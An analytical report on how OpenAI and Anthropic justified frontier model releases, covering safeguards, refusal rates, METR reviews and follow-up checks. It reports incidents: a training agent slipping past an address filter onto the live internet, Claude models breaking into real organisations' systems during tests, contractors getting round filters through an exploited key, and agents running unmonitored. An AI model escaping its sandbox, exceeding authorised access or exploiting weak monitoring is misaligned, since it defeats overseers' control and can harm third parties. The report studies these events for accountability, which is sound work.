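The monitoring can also act too late, because it runs alongside the model's work instead of approving each step in advance. Some requests through the developer interface carry nothing that links them together, so the system can raise an alert about them but can't pause the task.

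The safeguards also made Astra slightly less useful to biologists. SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards mistakenly blocked 4.7% of harmless biology requests, compared with 1% for Sol. But it also refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted it to refuse, up from 66.2%.

#### Access for defenders

Security professionals outside the small group of launch testers faced the tightest limits. OpenAI planned to admit more defenders through Daybreak Blue, an access level for people and organisations it has vetted.

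In the OpenAI card, the share of requests Astra completed depended heavily on the level of access. With standard access, it completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate that a flaw was exploitable, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. Defenders often need such demonstrations to decide what to repair first. For simulated attacks authorised by a system's owner, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Daybreak Blue users could also get complete help with finding and patching flaws, but Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced hacking requests.

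OpenAI's arrangement was thus much the same as Anthropic's with Fable and Mythos. According to the card, OpenAI plans to permit more advanced defensive work in stages, as it gets better at verifying people and distinguishing their requests from an attacker's. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, a product for security work, on 5 November, two months after Astra went on sale.

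### Where benefits entered the reasoning

OpenAI mentioned benefits at almost every stage. On 7 August it wrote that models like Astra should help defenders fix flaws before attackers find them. On 1 September it called helping defenders "a central pillar" of its approach to safety and promised to make the benefits of AI broadly accessible. In October it added the argument about a "defender's window".

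None of this appears in the verdict, which addresses only risk, as OpenAI's ceiling allows. The completion rates for Daybreak Blue come closest to measuring benefit, but they measure how often Astra will perform tasks for defenders, not how many attacks the defenders prevent as a result.

The benefits did affect how OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI could have withheld the model's hacking ability from everyone, but it accepted some extra risk and gave that ability to people it had vetted. It could also have delayed the whole model by another month to fix the monitoring problem. It presumably thought the delay wasn't worth it, but it didn't publish the comparison.

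Suppose, as an invented example, that a month's earlier access was worth $500 million to users and that the catastrophe OpenAI feared would cost $200 billion. The expected benefit of releasing a month early would then exceed the expected harm only if early release raised the chance of the catastrophe by less than 1 in 400. Many people would find even that too high for one month. OpenAI may have believed that the real figure was far lower, but readers have neither its estimate of the risk nor that of the benefit.

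The framework also gives some weight to early release, without calling it a benefit. The Safety Advisory Group is supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk, so it should prefer a narrow restriction to a long delay when it thinks either would be sufficient.

### The second pause

On 20 September, 17 days after Astra's release, an AI agent in a training run got onto the live internet. OpenAI had meant it to search a stored copy of the web, but the agent found a gap in the system that filters internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case had also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

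OpenAI stopped that run immediately and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the fix. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted this as the company's second pause in three months.

The pause applied to research but not to products. OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. On 29 September, with the pause still in force, it added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. There is a reasonable case for treating research and products differently, because released models have safeguards that researchers often switch off. But the incident, which came less than a month after OpenAI restarted its large training run under stricter requirements, showed that the company had been wrong about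 one of its controls.

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases, which cover technical safeguards, operating practices, and investigations of misaligned behaviour. The company concedes that a safety case for an AI model can't yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

The September incident shows both the value and the limits of a safety case. Because OpenAI had written down its assumption about internet access, its staff could see immediately which part of the argument had failed and which runs depended on it. But the assumption was false, and a reviewer who checked only the logic would have missed the gap in the filter.

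The later changes targeted that kind of failure. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's November safeguards, describes training environments with no internet connection and an automatic stop if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. When someone orders a halt, the system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds. In August, OpenAI had expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

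### Whether the framework worked or bent

One argument that it worked is that OpenAI acted when it only suspected that Astra was Critical, before it had proof and before anyone outside could have known. It also paused valuable work while competing with Anthropic, monitored every use of Astra with tools, and kept the most dangerous abilities from ordinary users. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, this was possibly the first time that a leading developer had slowed one of its own models because of its hacking ability.

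Critics can point out that OpenAI announced it would rewrite the framework while Astra was waiting for approval. If a company changes its rules when they hold up a valuable model, outsiders have little reason to rely on the new ones. The announcement also came just after the disputed reorganisation of the preparedness team.

OpenAI didn't loosen the release test for Astra. When it announced the Critical finding, OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 framework and judged the model by that document's wording. All the August changes it described made its rules stricter.

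OpenAI had made the important loosening of its framework more than a year earlier, in 2025. Fortune reported at the time that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. The old framework rated models after safeguards, so Astra might still have qualified, but OpenAI would have had to argue that its safeguards lowered the risk two levels, from critical to medium. The 2025 version required only that OpenAI find the risk "sufficiently" small.

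A better criticism is that OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, but didn't. In September it still had no published standard for the most dangerous level in its policy. The same leadership decided what the safeguards had to achieve and whether they had achieved it, and announced that they had at the same time as it announced that the model was Critical.

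On 7 August, OpenAI could have avoided much of this doubt by publishing its pass marks, such as a minimum refusal rate against jailbreaks and a minimum share of sabotage attempts for its monitors to catch. It would then have had to report on 1 September whether Astra met them, and the results on hidden reasoning might have made that announcement harder to write.

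## Checking the decision after release

If a company publishes pass marks before a release, outsiders can also use them to check the decision later. Without them, almost any later event can seem to fit the decision. A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the decision was right, because a quiet year would be likely even if the true risk were ten times the company's estimate.

### What makes a decision checkable

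A developer can check the assumptions behind its estimate instead. Suppose the developer of Lockpick, the hypothetical flaw-finding model, assumes that the model's filters fail in 1% of attempts at misuse. Before release, it publishes that assumption and the test result that would reverse its decision. Hired testers will attack the filters 200 times a month, and if six or more attacks succeed, only vetted users will keep access. If the filters really fail 1% of the time, this rule will cause a false alarm in about 2% of months. If they fail 5% of the time, the testers have a 94% chance of detecting the problem in the first month.

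Before release, the developer should set the threshold at six successful attacks. Once seven attacks have succeeded and thousands of customers depend on Lockpick, staff will find it easy to argue that two of the seven shouldn't count.

The developer also needs to monitor the model for failures that testers missed, and to be able to withdraw it. It can do both with a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls. Anthropic (2026) described cases of people misusing Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, and tried to measure how much the model had added to the speed, scale and depth of their attacks. A trial with volunteers can't provide this evidence. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. OpenAI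 withdrew the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of this. Suppose someone finds a trick that raises Lockpick's yearly chance of causing a $50 billion attack to 200 in 10,000, for an expected harm of $1 billion a year. If Lockpick is hosted and its developer blocks the trick within a month, the expected harm during that month is about $83 million. If the weights are public and attackers use the trick for three years, the expected harm is $3 billion. The developer can still study how people use an open-weight model, but it can apply what it learns only to its next release.

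Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't erase what users have already learned from it, and the developer can monitor only the traffic it records.

### METR's review of the automated-research rating

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". It worried that models able to do research without people could speed up weapons development, or AI itself, faster than society could handle. METR examined the argument behind the rating. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), that argument comes down to four steps:

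1. AI research can serve as an early warning for other fields, because it is the field Anthropic understands best.
2. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's top model at the time, couldn't easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company.
3. The model therefore couldn't fully automate research in AI or other important fields.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low.

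The second step rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer they could choose was "Unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%, so even a unanimous result couldn't have established that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

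Five of the 16 participants initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote in the Risk Report that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct count was 15 of 16.

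The follow-up raised the number of reassuring answers from 11 to 15, but Anthropic contacted only the five people whose answers had implied a higher risk. If some of the other 11 had also misread the question, nobody would have found out. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

METR also doubted that employees could judge the model's effect on their own work. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. This suggests that the answers from Anthropic's staff could be very inaccurate, though an error in the same direction would mean that they had overrated Opus 4.6 rather than underrated it.

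The other steps also had gaps. Anthropic did not explicitly argue for using AI research as a warning for other fields, though METR thought the idea was probably right. METR was also uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to make the risk low. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the overall direction.

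#### Why METR still agreed with the rating

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but wrote that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". It agreed because its own tests had found the model incapable of the relevant research, and because people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating.

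Some of the evidence that supported the rating didn't exist when Anthropic published it. Months of public use without an incident are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but a developer can collect that evidence only by releasing the model first. If a model were dangerous, this method would reveal the danger only after the model had caused harm.

Anthropic responded by sharing more internal evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this useful but still relied on outside evidence for its conclusion. It also expected Anthropic to make two corrections by disclosing the unanswered question and specifying that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements. METR wrote a second version of its review to account for these corrections but recommended that readers use the original (METR, 2026). Neither correction would fix the survey's answer options or the gap between full automation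 and faster research.

The review had two limits. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it didn't remove anything. METR began work on 6 March and published on 8 May, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the model it reviewed was no longer the company's most capable.

#### A number to watch

By August, Anthropic had a test, CoBench, that could produce evidence against its decision. According to thezvi, CoBench measures how often a model can find the underlying cause of real problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2, the stronger model that Anthropic kept internal, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. Two more gains of 12.5 points, the difference between these two models, would bring the score above 85%.

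METR also reviewed the August report, with access to a private version and a large amount of unpublished data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models covered was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had said in August that AI had not yet doubled the company's research speed.

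METR published this in November, nearly four months after the date the report described, which is a long delay for an early warning. By then Anthropic was disclosing that it had met the threshold.

METR's review of the August section on misalignment was much lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic again had a veto. The reviewers made minor wording changes after Anthropic's feedback but didn't change their conclusions.

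### What Anthropic corrected in August

In the August report, Anthropic also corrected its February rating for biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against such weapons did not run on any of the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges without the filters. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

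The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off the filters, and it also turned off the logging of flagged requests, which should have revealed the problem. Outside companies had vetted the contractors, and many of those companies couldn't have screened out even the less skilled kind of attacker Anthropic worries about. Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of those companies, for instance in red-teaming (attacking a model to test its safeguards).

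To find out whether anyone had taken advantage of this, Anthropic used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the contractors had written.

| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| From deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| All others | 62 | All 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | |

Staff found a few conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world danger, partly because most of the conversations were short.

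The search was weakest among the red-teaming transcripts, where Anthropic had said an attacker might hide. Anthropic read a random sample of 30 of the 378 transcripts. If 10 of the 378 came from someone who had taken a red-teaming job to get help with a weapon, a sample that size would miss all 10 about 43% of the time. Reading the other 348 would have added little work to a search of 133 million exchanges.

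A few contractors also gained access to Mythos Preview while Anthropic was withholding it from the public. They exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, and Mythos Preview was available to them without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the access only from an outside tip, then shut it off within 90 minutes. thezvi thought the contractors were more likely to have copied the model's abilities into another model than to have used it for weapons.

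In another case, an employee's AI agents were running without monitoring on computers with access to very sensitive resources. Anthropic noticed only because one of the agents deleted many other jobs, apparently by accident. Even where monitoring was on, Anthropic checked only 0.2% of exchanges in some internal traffic where models used tools. At that rate, a model would have to misbehave in about 350 exchanges for Anthropic to have an even chance of checking at least one of them.

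#### The higher ratings

In February, Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Its estimate therefore depended on an unwritten assumption that everyone outside a few approved groups had to get past the filters. Anthropic now thinks there is a greater chance of "other, similar issues unknown to us".

| Danger | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models | Very low but not negligible | Low |
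| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible, since corrected to low | Low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low but not negligible |

Anthropic deserves credit for the correction because few people outside the company could have discovered the gap. The company said it published such failures partly so that other developers would look for the same ones. The Next Web found no comparable disclosure from a rival.

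The higher misalignment rating followed a dispute among senior staff. The dispute came to light through an unusual internal check, in which Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to company messages, documents and code and asked it to look for omissions in the draft report. In 24 minutes, the model produced a review that called the misalignment section largely faithful but one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review also criticised Anthropic for completely redacting an important incident when it could have published a general description. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them without fully addressing them.

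The review gave outsiders information they wouldn't otherwise have had. But a Claude model was judging evidence about whether Claude models are trustworthy, so a reassuring answer from it should count for little.

### What finding would have changed the verdict

In August, Anthropic reached the same overall conclusion as in February, that its work passed a cost-benefit test. That conclusion could have been justified despite the higher risk ratings. For example, if Anthropic's benefits are worth $10 billion a year and its expected harm rises from $16 million to $160 million, the benefits are still more than 60 times larger than the harm.

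A verdict is informative only if it could have been different. Suppose an outsider is 80% confident that Anthropic's benefits exceed its risks. If the company would report a pass 99% of the time when that is true and 95% of the time when it is false, a reported pass raises the outsider's confidence only to about 81%. If the company would instead report a failure 70% of the time when it is false, a pass would raise that confidence to about 93%.

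In each Risk Report, Anthropic's policy requires the company to cover changes in safeguards since the last report and consider whether decisions to use new models internally between reports still look reasonable. The policy doesn't require the company to name a finding that would reverse its decision that benefits outweigh risks, or to check whether the benefits it claimed earlier appeared.

Proof that a contractor had received weeks of help with a dangerous virus would have been the most obvious reason to change the verdict, but even that might not have been enough. Anthropic could have turned the filters back on, as it did anyway, and argued that its work as a whole still did more good than harm. A verdict on the whole company is very hard to reverse because almost any single failure has a less drastic remedy than giving up frontier AI.

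A break-even probability would make the decision easier to check. If Anthropic valued its models' benefits at $10 billion a year and expected a novel pandemic to cost $140 trillion, the risks would outweigh the benefits once the models added more than 1 in 14,000 to the yearly chance of such a pandemic. Narrower decisions are even easier to check. A decision to let contractors use a model without filters would no longer be justified once Anthropic discovered that the vendors' screening couldn't keep attackers out.

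### How outsiders have pressed for evidence

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. Its testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and 21 other members of Congress sent the company 17 questions and asked it to publish the logs (Casar, 2026).

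Anthropic had blamed operational failures, not misalignment, on the grounds that the models had believed the internet was simulated. Its published evidence for this belief was the models' written reasoning. The members pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether the company had tested the belief in any other way, such as by examining activity inside the models.

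Anthropic replied on 24 August but did not provide the logs. In a second letter, Casar wrote that the company had not fully answered most of the questions. He said it had not disclosed how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year, or whether the three incidents were the only ones. He added that it had described follow-up experiments but disclosed very little about their results. Casar also noted that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic had begun its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

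A week later Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found these tests in August while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

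In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real system. Anthropic didn't know about this in February, when it rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible."

Anthropic's explanation had changed by then too. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic still blamed poor operational security but added two alignment problems: the models had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The members of Congress had questioned the original explanation, but the timing doesn't prove that they caused the change.

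The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can use a subpoena to force a company to answer, which members of Congress can't do with a letter. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the agency reportedly demanded documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that people at other AI companies had received similar demands for testimony.

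The FTC investigates unfair or deceptive practices, so it can examine whether a company's statements about safety were true. It can also weigh benefits against harms, to a limited extent. Under US law, a practice that injures consumers is unfair only if they can't reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. This test was designed for injuries such as losses from fraud, which are much easier to measure than a small chance of a pandemic.

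#### Reviews of procedure

Anthropic has also promised to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy, this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the February report contained every required section and reached the board without assessing whether the rating for biological weapons was correct.

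Checking whether a company followed its own procedure still has some value, since a company that skips steps may skip important ones. In October 2024, Anthropic reported several lapses it had found in its own compliance. It had finished one set of tests three days late, which hardly matters. It had also run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, which could have made a model look safer than it was. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. It extended the time between tests from three months to six, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance.

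The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand a substantive review, but it had not demanded one for the August report when Anthropic published it. METR has reviewed the sections on automated research and misalignment, but not the judgment on whether benefits outweigh risks.

### Questions to ask about any release

A reader can judge any release decision by asking five questions:

1. **What alternatives did the company compare?** It should have considered at least a delay and a restricted release.
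2. **Which baseline did it use?** The risk and the benefit should both use the same one.
3. **Who could have said no?** That person needs to have seen the evidence before the release and to have had the power to stop it.
4. **What did the company leave unquantified?** A missing number matters most when a plausible value for it would change the decision.
5. **What would reverse the decision?** The company should have named the sign in advance, and someone should be looking for it.

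When Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available in June 2026, it publicly compared the release with one alternative, waiting for more precise filters, but gave no figures for what would be lost or gained by waiting. It measured Fable's risk against that of the models already on the market. By the same baseline, the benefit was only Fable's improvement over those models, which Anthropic didn't estimate.

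Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could have stopped the release, but the outside testers still attacking the filters could not. Anthropic also did not quantify how much harmless work the filters blocked.

Anthropic didn't publish a failure rate at which it would withdraw Fable. Fable went off sale because of the government's order, not because of a warning sign that Anthropic had named in advance.
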